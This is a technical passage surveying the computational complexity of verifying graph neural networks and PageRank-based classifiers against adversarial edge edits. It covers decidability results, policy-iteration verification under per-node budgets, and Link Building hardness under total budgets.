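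Max aggregation keeps only the largest entry in each position, so it cannot add up the neighbours' features directly. The proof therefore gives each number its own coordinate. The neighbour for $s_i$ has $s_i$ in position i and zeros elsewhere, so taking the maximum in each position records which neighbours are present. A further layer adds up the coordinates and compares the sum with t. The network has three layers, with vectors of up to n + 1 entries, so it has to grow with the instance.

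The number of features d has to grow in a construction that edits only the edges into one node v. Each of the d maxima comes from a single neighbour, so there are at most $|V|^d$ different results as long as v has a neighbour. If d were fixed, a verifier could go through all of them in polynomial time, working out for each one which neighbours the adversary has to remove or add.

The hardness comes from the number of subsets of edges the adversary can delete, not from the time needed to compute each prediction. In the reduction for sum, one prediction at v takes about n additions and a few other operations. The theorem does not contradict the polynomial-time algorithm for networks in which the number of layers, the number of incoming edges and the per-node budget are all constant. The network here has only two layers, but v has n + 1 incoming edges, and the adversary can delete all but one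 of them.

### Questions about all graphs

Whether an attack exists on a given graph is decidable, meaning that some algorithm always stops with the correct answer. The nodes are fixed and the set F is finite, so there are only finitely many graphs to try.

Other safety questions concern every possible graph. For example, a social platform that uses a graph neural network to identify automated accounts may want a proof that the network flags every account sending at least 100 messages a minute, whatever the account's connections. A verifier can no longer check each graph in turn, because there are infinitely many.

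In *Fundamental Limits in Formal Verification of Message-Passing Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) proved that no algorithm can answer all such questions for networks that classify whole graphs. These networks add up the final vectors of all nodes before choosing a label. The proof reduces from Post's Correspondence Problem, which is undecidable. The problem is to decide, given a set of tiles that each have an upper and a lower word, whether some sequence of tiles spells the same text along the top and the bottom. One of their examples has the tiles (aab, aa), (b, abb) and (ba, bb). Laying them in the order 1, 3, 1, 2 gives "aabbaaabb" on both sides.

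A graph can represent such a solution as two chains of nodes, one for each text, with extra edges that mark where the tiles begin. Sälzer and Lange translate any set of tiles into a network that outputs 0 exactly when its input graph encodes a correct solution. The network needs only one message-passing layer, followed by a sum over all nodes. Solutions can be arbitrarily long, so a verifier cannot rule out an output of 0 by checking only graphs up to some fixed size.

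Verifying node classification is easier if the number of neighbours per node has a known limit. One can unfold the part of the graph that affects an L-layer network's prediction for a node into a tree of depth L without changing the prediction. Because the degree is limited, there are finitely many tree shapes. Sälzer and Lange turn the computation on each shape into an ordinary feedforward network whose inputs are the node features, and existing algorithms can verify that network. The problem is therefore decidable even if the features can take infinitely many values. They point out that a fixed graph with a bounded number of edits is a special case.

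Without a degree limit, decidability depends on the activation function. *Decidability of Graph Neural Networks via Logical Characterizations* (Benedikt, Lu and Tan, 2024) translates networks into logical formulas and gives decision procedures for activations that stop changing beyond some value. One such activation is the truncated ReLU, which outputs 0 for inputs below 0 and 1 for inputs above 1. If the node features are colours, coded as zeros and ones, and the weights are rational, a network with such an activation can produce only finitely many values. The ordinary ReLU has no upper limit, and some of the decidability results fail for it.

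Even where the problem is decidable, it can be much harder than verification on a given graph. PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains both NP and coNP. NEXPTIME is the counterpart of NP in which the proof of a "yes" answer, and the time to check it, may be exponentially long. Three works place questions about all graphs in these classes:

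- Sälzer, Schwarzentruber and Troquard (2025), in *Verifying Quantized Graph Neural Networks is PSPACE-complete*, study networks that store every number in a fixed number of bits, as software does.
- *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable* (2025) adds a global readout, which lets each node also use a sum over all nodes in the graph.
- Sälzer (2026), in *Degree-bounded Satisfiability of Local MPNNs with Sum Aggregation is NEXPTIME-hard*, allows fractions of any length as features but limits the degree.

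The table gives the complexity of deciding whether some permitted input receives an unwanted label. All the networks in it classify nodes and use sum aggregation.

| Permitted inputs | Network | Complexity | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| edits to one given graph | ReLU | NP-complete | Lu and colleagues |
| all graphs, fixed number of bits | local aggregation | PSPACE-complete | Sälzer, Schwarzentruber and Troquard |
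| all graphs, fixed number of bits | with global readout | NEXPTIME-complete | *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable* |
| graphs of degree at most 3, any fractions as features | truncated ReLU | NEXPTIME-complete | Sälzer |
| all undirected graphs with coloured nodes | ReLU | undecidable | Sälzer, citing earlier work |

The jump from NP to PSPACE comes from the size of the counterexamples. On a given graph, the list of edits in an attack is never longer than F. When any graph is allowed, the smallest counterexample may be a tree whose size is exponential in the number of layers. Sälzer, Schwarzentruber and Troquard explore this tree one branch at a time, so their algorithm needs only polynomial memory. They also prove that the problem remains PSPACE-hard with 3-bit numbers, so rounding doesn't remove this difficulty, although it does remove the difficulty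 in the Subset Sum reduction.

If the number of layers is constant and the degree limit is small, the counterexample tree has only polynomially many nodes. Sälzer, Schwarzentruber and Troquard note that verification is then in coNP, the same class as robustness verification on a given graph.

Verification is harder when features can have unlimited length, because the digits of one fraction can encode a computer's entire memory. Sälzer uses this to represent an exponentially long computation as a binary tree. The root stores the first and last states of the computation, each child covers half of its parent's portion, and each leaf contains a single step. Every node needs at most three neighbours, and the tree's depth is only polynomial, so a network with polynomially many layers can check every step and pass any error up to the root. The result comes from a preprint, in which Sälzer credits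 the proof idea to the AI model GPT-6 Astra.

The complexity of inference is a poor guide to the complexity of verification, as the global readout shows. A readout adds a sum over all nodes to a layer, and an ordinary message-passing network can imitate it if the graph has a second set of edges joining every node to every other. *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable* concludes that the readout has no significant effect on the complexity of inference. A verifier for all graphs cannot use this construction, because it would also have to ensure that the second set of edges is complete in every graph it considers. On a given graph, the nodes are fixed, so the second set of edges is too, and deciding whether an attack exists stays in NP with or without a readout.

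## PageRank-based models with a budget per node: exact verification in polynomial time

In the hard instances for message-passing networks, the adversary controls a sum that is the input to a ReLU. This cannot happen in PageRank-based models, because they apply all their ReLUs before they use the graph. For one such model, π-PPNP, Bojchevski and Günnemann gave an exact verifier that runs in polynomial time if the adversary's only budget limits the number of changes to each node's outgoing edges.

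### The margin as an average over a random walk

The personalized PageRank π_t(u) is the long-run share of time that a random walker starting at the target t spends at node u. At every step, the walker follows a random outgoing edge with probability α or jumps back to t with probability 1 − α. Nodes that are easy to reach from t get large shares, and the shares of all nodes add up to one.

Let $P = D^{-1}A$ be the matrix of step probabilities. Its entry P_ij is one divided by the number of i's outgoing edges if the edge (i, j) exists, and zero otherwise. Then π_t is row t of the matrix

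$$(1-\alpha)(I-\alpha P)^{-1} = (1-\alpha)\left(I + \alpha P + \alpha^2P^2 + \dots\right).$$

The term with $P^k$ covers the moments when the walker is k steps past its last jump.

In π-PPNP, the score of class c at node t is the average of the fixed scores H_uc, weighted by π_t(u). The margin of the predicted class y over a rival c is therefore

$$m_c(t) = \sum_u \pi_t(u)\,(H_{uy} - H_{uc}) = -\sum_u \pi_t(u)\, r_u, \qquad r_u = H_{uc} - H_{uy}.$$

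The adversary receives a reward r_u each time the walker visits node u. The sign of r_u is the opposite of the one used earlier for inference, so a large r_u now means that u's own features favour the rival class. To flip the label, the adversary has to steer the walker towards such nodes until the average reward is positive.

Once H is fixed, the margin is a linear function of the PageRank vector. Bojchevski and Günnemann's method needs only this property, so it also covers two older techniques. In label propagation, H contains the known labels of the training nodes instead of a network's scores. In feature propagation, H is the node features multiplied by the weights of a linear classifier.

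However, the margin is not linear in the edits. A new edge at node i makes the walker less likely to take each of the other edges leaving i, and the effect on π_t depends on how often the walker visits i and where it can go next.

### The attack as a Markov decision process

The same kind of problem came up earlier for website owners, who can choose links to raise a page's PageRank. Csáji, Jungers and Blondel (2009), in *PageRank Optimization by Edge Selection*, proved that one can find the best choice of links in polynomial time. They treated the problem as a Markov decision process. In each state of such a process, one chooses from a set of actions, and the chosen action determines the probabilities of the next state and may earn a reward.

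For an attack on π-PPNP, the states are the nodes. An action at node i is a set of outgoing edges that F and the per-node budget b_i allow. The walker then moves along one of these edges at random. Each visit to i gives a reward of r_i, after which the walk continues with probability α.

The value x_i is the total reward the walker can expect if it starts at i and stops at its first jump. It satisfies

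$$x_i = r_i + \alpha \cdot \big(\text{average of } x_j \text{ over the out-neighbours } j \text{ of } i\big),$$

or $(I-\alpha P)x = r$ in matrix form. The margin at t is $-(1-\alpha)x_t$, so the label changes when x_t becomes positive.

General methods for such processes usually enumerate the actions in each state, which is impractical here because a node can have exponentially many possible lists of edges. But given the values x, the best list at a node is the one with the highest average value, and a verifier can search for it by ranking individual edges.

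It also matters that the adversary can choose each node's list independently of the others. A budget on each node's outgoing edges allows this because every directed edge belongs to exactly one list. Under a total budget, the choices would depend on each other, since an edit at one node leaves fewer for the rest.

### Policy iteration

A policy is a choice of one action for every state, so here it is an admissible graph. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes policy iteration as an alternation of two steps, in which one computes the values of the current policy and then uses them to find a better one. Bojchevski and Günnemann's version works as follows, starting from any admissible graph:

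1. Solve $(I-\alpha P)x = r$ for the current graph.
2. At each node i, compute the average value λ_i of its current out-neighbours. This equals $(x_i - r_i)/\alpha$.
3. Give every fragile pair (i, j) a gain. If the edge is missing from the original graph, the gain from inserting it is x_j − λ_i. If the edge is present there, the gain from deleting it is λ_i − x_j.
4. At each node, select the b_i pairs with the largest gains, leaving out any whose gain is not positive. Apply exactly these edits to the original graph.
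5. Stop if the selection is the same as in the previous round. Otherwise return to step 1.

Step 4 always starts from the original graph, so a later round can drop an edit that an earlier one made.

A small example has three nodes t, a and b, with α = 0.5. The edges t→a, a→t and b→t are present and fixed. The edges t→b and a→b are missing and fragile, and the adversary may make one edit at each node. The rewards are 0 at t, −1 at a and 0.9 at b.

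In the original graph, a walker from t can only alternate between t and a. It spends two thirds of its time at t and one third at a, which gives a margin of 0.333. The values are −0.667 at t, −1.333 at a and 0.567 at b. Node t's only out-neighbour is a, and a's only out-neighbour is t, so b's value exceeds the out-neighbour average by 1.900 for t and by 1.233 for a. Both gains are positive, so the algorithm inserts the edges from t to b and from a to b.

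In the second round, the averages are 0.08 at t and 0.48 at a, and the value at b is now 0.92. The gains are still positive, so the selection stays the same and the algorithm stops. The margin at t is now −0.02, which means the label has changed.

| Edges inserted | x_t | x_a | x_b | Margin at t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | −0.667 | −1.333 | 0.567 | 0.333 |
| a→b | −0.477 | −0.954 | 0.662 | 0.238 |
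| t→b | −0.033 | −1.017 | 0.883 | 0.017 |
| both | 0.040 | −0.760 | 0.920 | −0.020 |

Neither edge changes the label by itself, so a verifier that tried edits one at a time would miss the attack. Together the two edges lower the margin by 0.353, which is less than the sum of their separate effects (0.317 + 0.095 = 0.412).

### Why the final graph is the worst one

The algorithm compares only single edges with an average, but its result is optimal among exponentially many graphs. The proof assumes that every node has at least one outgoing edge that the adversary cannot delete, so the averages always exist.

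The first part concerns a single node i. For any list M of out-neighbours that the budget permits, define its surplus as

$$\sum_{j \in M} (x_j - \lambda_i).$$

The surplus of M equals the surplus of the original list plus the gains of the edits that lead to M. Step 4 therefore finds the permitted list with the largest surplus by ranking the edges at i once, without checking each list separately. The current list has a surplus of zero because λ_i is its average. If the algorithm selects the current list again, no permitted list has a positive surplus, so none has an average above λ_i.

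The second part shows that a graph is optimal if no single node can improve its average. Let x be the values in the final graph, and let P′ and x′ be the matrix and values of any other admissible graph. No list in the other graph has a higher average of x than the corresponding list in the final graph, so $x \ge r + \alpha P'x$ at every node. Subtracting $x' = r + \alpha P'x'$ gives

$$x - x' \ge \alpha P'(x - x').$$

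Let m be the smallest value of x − x′ over all nodes. At the node where it occurs, the right-hand side is α times an average of differences that are all at least m, so m ≥ αm. Since α is below one, m cannot be negative. The final graph therefore has the highest possible value at every node.

The same argument with the two graphs swapped shows that, unless there are exact ties, each round raises some values and lowers none. The algorithm therefore never returns to an earlier graph, and because there are only finitely many graphs, it must stop.

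The proof does not depend on the target node, so for a given pair of classes, the same graph is the worst case for every node, as the last row of the table illustrates. A verifier can therefore run the algorithm once for each ordered pair of a predicted class and a rival, and read off the margins of all nodes with that predicted class. Cora-ML has seven classes, so the whole graph takes 42 runs. Bojchevski and Günnemann count K × K runs for K classes, but this includes K runs that would compare a class with itself.

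If the worst-case margin is negative, the final graph is itself a successful attack.

In the worst-case graph, many nodes may link to the same node. Fercoq, Akian and colleagues (2010) proved in *Ergodic Control and Polyhedral approaches to PageRank Optimization* that every page whose links one controls should point to the same "master page", the one with the highest value, if it is allowed to. On a citation graph where the adversary can insert any edge, even a budget of one edit per node could therefore permit a very large attack, with thousands of new edges to the same paper.

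### How many rounds it takes

Each round takes polynomial time because it solves one linear system and ranks the fragile edges. The total time depends on the number of rounds, on which Bojchevski and Günnemann make two different claims. They write in the main text that the algorithm finds the optimum "in a number of steps independent of the size of the graph", but their proof in the appendix refers to a weakly polynomial time that depends on the number of fragile edges, where "weakly" means that the bound may also grow with the number of digits in the input.

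For the second claim they cite Hollanders, Delvenne and Jungers (2011), who studied the same type of algorithm in *Policy Iteration is well suited to optimize PageRank*. Their theorem for a fixed α gives a bound of

$$O\!\left(\frac{n^2\log(n\delta)}{1-\alpha}\right)$$

rounds, where n is the number of nodes and δ the length of the input in bits. This does depend on the size of the graph. That the number of rounds is polynomial in the number of fragile edges is only a conjecture in their paper. The best general bound they give in terms of the number f of such edges is exponential, of order 2^f/f.

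The evidence for the conjecture is good. Hollanders and colleagues generated more than 200 million small random instances and found none that needed more than f rounds. They also proved that f rounds are enough if all the fragile edges leave the same node. On larger random graphs, the algorithm always needed fewer than eight rounds. However, none of these tests included a budget.

Value iteration, which Fercoq and colleagues use, finds an approximate solution in a number of passes that does not depend on the size of the graph. Each pass replaces every x_i with r_i plus α times the best average available at i, without solving a linear system. This multiplies the largest error by at most α. If rewards are scaled so that the initial error is at most one, reaching a precision of ε takes about log ε / log α passes.

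Policy iteration has the same guarantee if each round selects the list with the highest average at every node. Step 4 doesn't always do this, because it maximises the surplus. Suppose a node's only out-neighbour has value 0, and the adversary can insert edges to nodes with values 10 and 1. Both gains are positive, so with a budget of two, Step 4 inserts both edges and the average becomes 3.67. Inserting only the edge to the node with value 10 would give 5. The next round corrects this if the values stay roughly the same, since 1 is then below the average.

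To find the highest average directly, a verifier can try every permitted number of deletions and insertions and combine the best edits of each kind, as for mean aggregation. The same procedure works if insertions and deletions have different costs, because the costs only determine which combinations fit within a node's budget. *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* (Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann, 2023) extends existing robustness proofs for graphs to such costs.

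With this rule, the margin after k rounds is within α^k R of the worst case, where R is the difference between the largest and smallest reward. For α = 0.85 and R = 10, 43 rounds guarantee an error below 0.01. Bojchevski and Günnemann's own rule has a weaker guarantee. A comparison of the surpluses shows that each round reduces the error by a factor of at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\alpha}{2b+1},$$

where b is the largest per-node budget. This is still independent of the number of nodes if b is constant.

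An exact verifier needs only the sign of the worst-case margin, so it can often stop early with a rough estimate. If no permitted change to any node's list would raise α times the average at that node by more than ε, the worst-case margin is at most ε below the current one. This is because each visit can add at most ε to the total reward, the walker makes 1/(1 − α) visits on average before it jumps, and the factor 1 − α in the margin cancels this number.

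Verification is difficult when the worst-case margin is extremely close to zero. If α and the scores are fractions of limited length, the margin is also a fraction of limited length, and a nonzero margin can be as small as about 2^(−n log n). For fixed α, the algorithm is guaranteed to distinguish such a margin from zero after on the order of n log n rounds. The problem is therefore in P, but the proven number of rounds for an exact answer grows with the graph.

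| Method | Bound on the number of rounds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Value iteration, Fercoq and colleagues | log ε / log α | precision ε |
| Policy iteration, Hollanders and colleagues | n² log(nδ)/(1 − α) | exact |
| Policy iteration, conjecture by Hollanders and colleagues | polynomial in the number of fragile edges | exact |

Fercoq and colleagues also find that optimising PageRank takes only a logarithmic factor longer than computing it once to the same precision. The extra factor comes from sorting the candidate links. For a given class pair, verifying π-PPNP to a fixed precision can therefore take little more time than inference on a graph that contains all the fragile edges.

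All these bounds get worse as α approaches one. Csáji and colleagues avoid this with a linear program that can be solved in polynomial time even if α is part of the input. They place an extra state with two actions on each fragile edge (i, j). "On" sends the walker to j, and "off" sends it back to i to draw again. If i has p fixed edges and k fragile edges that are on, the walker eventually leaves through each of these edges with probability 1/(p + k), exactly as in the edited graph. This replaces the exponentially many lists at i with one yes-or-no choice per fragile edge. Bojchevski and Günnemann showed that a per-node budget adds only one linear constraint for each node.

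### Tests on citation graphs

Bojchevski and Günnemann tested the method on three citation graphs, Cora-ML, Citeseer and PubMed. They trained π-PPNP with one hidden layer of 64 units and α = 0.85. In one setting the adversary could only delete edges, and in the other it could insert or delete any edge. In both, the edges of a spanning tree stayed fixed so that every node remained reachable.

The per-node budget depended on the number of edges d_v at the node:

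$$b_v = \max(d_v - 11 + s,\ 0).$$

For attack strength s = 1, the adversary can edit only nodes with more than ten edges. For s = 10, it can make d_v − 1 edits at every node. The formula gives well-connected nodes larger budgets because earlier work found their labels harder to change.

The share of robust nodes fell as s increased, and it was much lower when the adversary could also insert edges. π-PPNP was more robust than label propagation and feature propagation. Because the method is exact, it found an attack on every node it did not certify as robust.

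Nodes were more robust when more of the nodes within two steps shared their class. Lowering α also improved robustness considerably, because it gives more weight to the target's own features, and it reduced accuracy by at most 0.5%. This defence presumably works less well on data where the features predict the class poorly.

In practice, the algorithm needed only a few rounds and a few seconds in total with 10,000 fragile edges. It also took a few seconds on random graphs with more than 10,000 nodes.

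Bojchevski and Günnemann then used the worst-case margin in training. This is usually difficult because the worst graph changes with the weights. In π-PPNP, the derivative of the worst-case margin at t with respect to the score H_uy is π_t(u) in the worst graph, which the verifier has already found. Training against attacks with s = 10 raised the share of nodes robust to attacks of that strength by around 13%. On Citeseer, the F1 score, a measure of classification quality, rose from 0.70 to 0.72 or 0.73, depending on the training objective.

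The main text lists 44,324 edges for PubMed and the appendix lists 88,648, exactly twice as many, for the same number of nodes. The experiments therefore appear to represent each citation as two directed edges. If so, an adversary could delete one direction and keep the other, which is impossible in an undirected graph.

### Undirected edges

An undirected edge between u and v is in both nodes' lists, so the adversary can no longer choose the lists independently. In the three-node example, suppose t is now linked to both a and b in both directions, and only the pair a, b is fragile. The margin at t is 0.017. Inserting a→b alone lowers it to −0.02 and flips the label. Inserting an undirected edge also adds b→a, which leads the walker from b to the node with the lowest reward. The margin then rises to 0.02, so the label is safe.

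Policy iteration has no step for such trade-offs, but it can still serve as a one-sided test for undirected graphs. Every undirected edit corresponds to two directed edits, each counted once against its source node's budget, so if no directed attack succeeds, no undirected attack can. The converse fails, as the example shows, so the experiments probably underestimate the shares of nodes that are robust to undirected attacks.

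The problem can become hard when the choice of edges at one node restricts the choice at another. Csáji and colleagues proved that maximising PageRank is NP-hard if certain pairs of edges exclude each other. They reduce from 3SAT, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether variables can be set to true or false so that every clause in a list is satisfied. Each clause gives three conditions, such as "x is true" or "y is false", at least one of which must hold.

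The graph has one node per clause, with three fragile edges to an exit, one for each condition. Two edges exclude each other if their conditions contradict each other or belong to the same clause. If some assignment satisfies all the clauses, every clause node can have an exit, and the walker returns to its starting point within 77 steps on average. Otherwise, some clause node has no exit, the walker stays there until it jumps, and the average return time is at least 99 steps.

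This doesn't prove that verification on undirected graphs is hard, because undirected edges impose a different rule, under which two directed edges are either both present or both absent. The proof also needs a jump probability of 1/(100m) for m clauses, so it doesn't apply to a fixed α such as 0.85. Csáji and colleagues leave open whether the result holds for fixed α. They also show that undirected edges make the problem easy for ordinary PageRank without jumps, where a node's PageRank is proportional to its number of edges. That formula doesn't hold when the walker keeps jumping back to the target.

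### Other ways to weight the edges

The row normalisation in π-PPNP is important for policy iteration as described above, because with the original PPNP's weights, $1/\sqrt{d_i d_j}$, an edit at i also changes the weights of edges from other nodes to i.

If the edges are directed and d counts outgoing edges, a change of variables removes this problem. The argument is derived here and does not come from Bojchevski and Günnemann. PPNP's weight matrix equals $D^{1/2}PD^{-1/2}$, so its margin at t is

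$$-(1-\alpha)\sqrt{d_t}\;x_t, \qquad \text{where } (I-\alpha P)x = D^{-1/2}r.$$

The factor $\sqrt{d_t}$ is positive, so it doesn't affect the sign. The reward at node i becomes $r_i/\sqrt{d_i}$, which depends only on the length of i's own list, so the nodes' choices are again independent. For each possible number of insertions and deletions, the reward is fixed and a verifier can find the best list by ranking. Policy iteration therefore still gives the correct sign, apart from rounding errors in the square roots.

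This does not help with the citation graphs on which PPNP usually runs, because their edges are undirected.

### A finite number of propagation steps

The earlier formula for the gap between APPNP's scores after K steps and PPNP's exact scores also limits the gap between their margins. If both models use the row-normalised matrix P, and m is the vector of exact margins, the formula becomes

$$m^{(K)} - m = \alpha^K P^K(-r - m).$$

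Each entry of m is a weighted average of entries of −r, so no entry of −r − m exceeds R in absolute value. Multiplying by $P^K$ averages these entries, which cannot increase their largest absolute value, so the error is at most α^K R on every admissible graph.

If the worst-case margin of π-PPNP is above α^K R for every rival, the K-step model is also robust. If it is below −α^K R for some rival, the same attack flips the K-step model's label. Between these bounds, the result for π-PPNP doesn't determine whether the K-step model is robust. In the three-node example, using ten steps changes the margin by at most 0.002, so all four signs in the table stay the same. With α = 0.85, the error after ten steps can be as large as 0.197R, which may be larger than many margins.

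The decision process can't simply stop after K steps, because the best list at a node can then depend on how many steps remain. The adversary would have to change the graph while the model is running. Allowing this anyway gives a one-sided test. A verifier starts with u = r and K times replaces each u_i by

$$(1-\alpha)r_i + \alpha \cdot \big(\text{best average of } u \text{ available at } i\big).$$

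If u_t is negative after the final step for every rival class, no fixed graph can flip the K-step model's label, because the test gives the adversary more freedom than a real one has. The test certifies every node that the error bound would prove robust, and it may certify others.

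## PageRank-based models with a total budget: hardness and a one-sided test

Policy iteration fails under a total budget because each edit at one node leaves fewer for the others. If the adversary may make ten edits in the whole graph, ranking the edges at each node doesn't determine how many of the ten to make there.

Under a total budget, the worst graph also depends on the target. In the three-node example, an adversary allowed one edit does more harm by changing t→b if the target is t, and by changing a→b if the target is a. A verifier therefore has to treat each target separately, whereas with per-node budgets one run covers a whole class of nodes.

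### The Link Building problem

The hardness results for total budgets also come from work on website owners who want a higher PageRank. *Link Building* (Olsen, 2009) studies this problem: given a directed graph, a node v and a number k, choose k other nodes so that adding a link from each of them to v maximizes v's PageRank. The problem uses ordinary PageRank, in which the walker jumps to a uniformly random node instead of back to a fixed start.

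Adding links to v from nodes that have a high PageRank and few outgoing links may not raise v's PageRank the most, because the new links affect each other. In one of Olsen's examples, a graph with eight nodes, links from the two most popular candidates raise v's PageRank to 0.367, but links from the best pair raise it to 0.375.

The loss can be much larger. Olsen, Viglas and Zvedeniouk (2012), in *An Approximation Algorithm for the Link Building Problem*, constructed graphs in which the best choice gives v about 13.8 times the PageRank that this strategy achieves, for α = 0.85. The strategy picks k nodes that form a cycle and get much of their PageRank from walkers going round it. Once they all link to v, half of the walkers leave the cycle at every step, so each link adds far less to v's PageRank than the nodes' original PageRank suggested. The best sources are k dead ends that v links to,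 because walkers who leave v can then return directly.

### The reduction from Independent Set

Independent Set is the problem of deciding whether an undirected graph has k nodes of which no two are joined by an edge. It is NP-complete even if every node has exactly three neighbours. Olsen reduces from the case where all nodes have the same number d of neighbours. Call this graph U. In the version without parallel links, the new directed graph has three parts:

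1. Each edge of U becomes two links, one in each direction.
2. Each node of U also links to M − d filler nodes, which link only to each other. Every node of U therefore has M outgoing links.
3. The node v and an extra node w link only to each other.

The adversary may add k links to v, but only from nodes of U. These nodes all start with the same PageRank, so they look equally good at first. A new link from u to v diverts a fraction 1/(M+1) of the walkers who follow a link from u, so u's neighbours in U receive slightly fewer. If one of these neighbours also links to v, it passes fewer walkers on to v. The best choice is therefore a set in which no two nodes are neighbours, provided M is large enough to make longer routes through U negligible. Olsen uses M = 2d²k³/(1 − α²).

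Suppose U is a square of four nodes, with k = 2, α = 0.85 and M = 32, which is large enough here. One walker starts at each corner, and we count visits to the two chosen corners until the walkers jump or leave the square. The expected count is 2.1120 for opposite corners and 2.1104 for adjacent ones. The increase in v's PageRank is proportional to this count, so opposite corners raise the PageRank more. An algorithm that always finds the maximum would choose them despite the tiny difference, and so would solve Independent Set.

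Csáji and colleagues conjectured in the same year that optimising PageRank becomes NP-hard if one limits how many fragile links can be active at once. Link Building is a special case of that problem, so Olsen's theorem confirms the conjecture.

### What "W[1]-hard" and "no FPTAS" mean

Trying every set of k sources solves Link Building, but the running time then has k in the exponent. Parameterized complexity studies whether such an exponent can be avoided. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if some algorithm solves it in time $f(k)\cdot n^c$, where n is the input size, c is a constant and f may grow arbitrarily fast. A larger k then multiplies the running time without changing the power of n.

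Vertex Cover is fixed-parameter tractable, and Olsen notes that people have solved it for large graphs with k = 400. For Independent Set, the best algorithm he cites takes time of order $n^{0.792k}$. Independent Set is among the hardest problems in W[1], a class of parameterized problems. A problem is W[1]-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in W[1], and most researchers believe no W[1]-hard problem is fixed-parameter tractable. Olsen's reduction leaves k unchanged, so Link Building is W[1]-hard when the number of new links is the parameter.

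Link Building also has no fully polynomial-time approximation scheme (FPTAS) unless P = NP. An FPTAS takes any ε > 0 and finds a solution worth at least 1 − ε times the best, in time polynomial in both the input size and 1/ε. Some NP-hard problems, such as Knapsack, have one. In Olsen's graphs, the best independent set has a higher value than every other choice, by a relative gap of order $1/(nd^6k^9)$ or more. An FPTAS with ε below this gap would run in polynomial time and return an independent set whenever one of size k exists.

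The size of the gap also means that the hardness doesn't depend on very long numbers, unlike the hardness shown by the Subset Sum reduction for message-passing networks. The degrees in the graph and the precision needed to detect the gap grow only polynomially.

### An approximation within a constant factor

A weaker guarantee is possible. Olsen and his co-authors start from the formula

$$\pi_v = \frac{1-\alpha}{n}\; z_{vv}\Big(1 + \sum_{i \ne v} r_{iv}\Big),$$

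where $r_{iv}$ is the probability that a walker from i reaches v before it jumps, and $z_{vv}$ is the expected number of visits to v, including the first, by a walker that starts there. Their algorithm, r-Greedy, adds one link at a time, always the one that most increases the part in brackets.

They prove that this part has diminishing returns: a link adds no more to it after other links are in place than it would have added before. For such functions, greedy selection is known to reach at least 1 − 1/e of the maximum, or about 63%. The algorithm ignores $z_{vv}$, but this number always lies between 1 and 1/(1 − α²). The final PageRank is therefore at least

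$$(1-\alpha^2)\left(1-\tfrac1e\right)$$

times the best possible. For α = 0.85 the best choice is at most 5.7 times better, and at most 1.58 times better if $z_{vv}$ cannot be improved. There are also graphs on which r-Greedy misses the optimum by a factor close to 3.6, because it overlooks short loops back to v.

r-Greedy is a polynomial-time approximation algorithm, so *A Note on Valid Inequalities for PageRank Optimization with Edge Selection Constraints* (2024) overstates the hardness result when it describes it as ruling out any polynomial-time approximation. In 2012 it was open whether Link Building has an approximation scheme that runs in polynomial time for each fixed ε, though its running time may grow very quickly as ε shrinks.

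A constant-factor approximation guarantee is of little use for verification. Suppose a label flips once v's PageRank exceeds 0.03, and r-Greedy reaches 0.01. The true maximum could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.057, so the node may or may not be robust.

### From Link Building to a node's label

Bojchevski and Günnemann apply Olsen's result to the problem of maximising a weighted sum of PageRank scores over all admissible graphs, which their Proposition 4 states is W[1]-hard and has no FPTAS when there is a total budget. The proof treats Link Building as the special case in which the walker restarts at a uniformly random node, the reward is 1 at v and 0 elsewhere, the fragile edges are the pairs that point to v, and the total budget is k. Adding a link to v never lowers v's PageRank, so it makes no difference whether the adversary must add exactly k links or may add fewer.

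The proof also sets every per-node budget to one. This does not restrict the adversary, because the budgets count outgoing edges and each source has only one fragile edge. The problem therefore stays hard even with a small per-node budget on outgoing edges. A budget on incoming edges would restrict these attacks, since all the edited edges point to v.

Olsen's main construction uses parallel links, which Bojchevski and Günnemann's graphs don't allow. The version with filler nodes avoids parallel links, but F must then exclude the links from filler nodes to v. This is allowed because the general problem permits any F.

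A larger gap is that the proposition concerns a uniform restart, whereas π-PPNP labels a node t using a walk that always restarts at t. The following argument, made here, closes it. Add a new node t to the graph, with fixed edges to all n other nodes and no edges pointing back. A walker that starts at t follows an edge with probability α and lands on a uniformly random node. From there it behaves like an ordinary PageRank walker until its next jump, which returns it to t. Hence

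$$\pi_t(v) = \alpha\,\pi_v,$$

where $\pi_v$ is v's PageRank with a uniform restart in the graph without t.

Now let every node have a score of θ for the current class. The rival's score is 1 at v and 0 everywhere else. Because the PageRank weights add up to one, the margin at t is

$$\theta - \pi_t(v) = \theta - \alpha\,\pi_v,$$

so the label flips exactly when v's PageRank exceeds θ/α.

It remains to find a θ that separates independent sets from all others without knowing whether an independent set of size k exists. Let C be the expected number of visits to the chosen nodes, counted as in the square example. Then

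$$\pi_v = \frac1n + \frac{\alpha\, C}{n(1+\alpha)(M+1)}.$$

If the new links took no walkers away from U, then C would be kM/(M − αd). Each pair of neighbours among the chosen nodes reduces C by at least 2α/(M(M+1)). With M = 4kd², the reduction for an independent set, which comes only from longer routes, is less than α/(M(M+1)). A suitable threshold is therefore

$$C^* = \frac{kM}{M-\alpha d} - \frac{3\alpha}{2M(M+1)},$$

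and θ is α times the PageRank that corresponds to it. For the square, C* is 2.1110, which lies between 2.1104 for adjacent corners and 2.1120 for opposite ones.

For π-PPNP with a total budget, deciding whether an attack exists is therefore NP-complete, and it is W[1]-hard when parameterized by the total budget. Verifying robustness is coNP-complete. These results hold for any fixed rational α between 0 and 1, even if the adversary can only insert edges, can make at most one edit per source, and cannot edit any edge at t.

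The problem is also hard with deletions alone, by a similar argument derived here. Let every node of U start with a link to v, and let the adversary delete up to k of these links to lower v's PageRank. The nodes that keep their links should have many edges between them, so that they take as many walkers from each other as possible. Since all nodes of U have the same degree, this is equivalent to having as many edges as possible among the k nodes that lose their links. Ideally, these k nodes form a clique, a set in which every two nodes are joined.

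Finding a clique of size k is the same as finding an independent set of size k in the complementary graph, where edges and non-edges are swapped. If every node of U has d neighbours, the nodes of the complementary graph also have equal degrees, so both kinds of hardness carry over. Setting M to 4d² times the number of nodes in U is enough to make longer routes negligible. The two classes exchange their scores, so the label flips when v's PageRank falls below the threshold.

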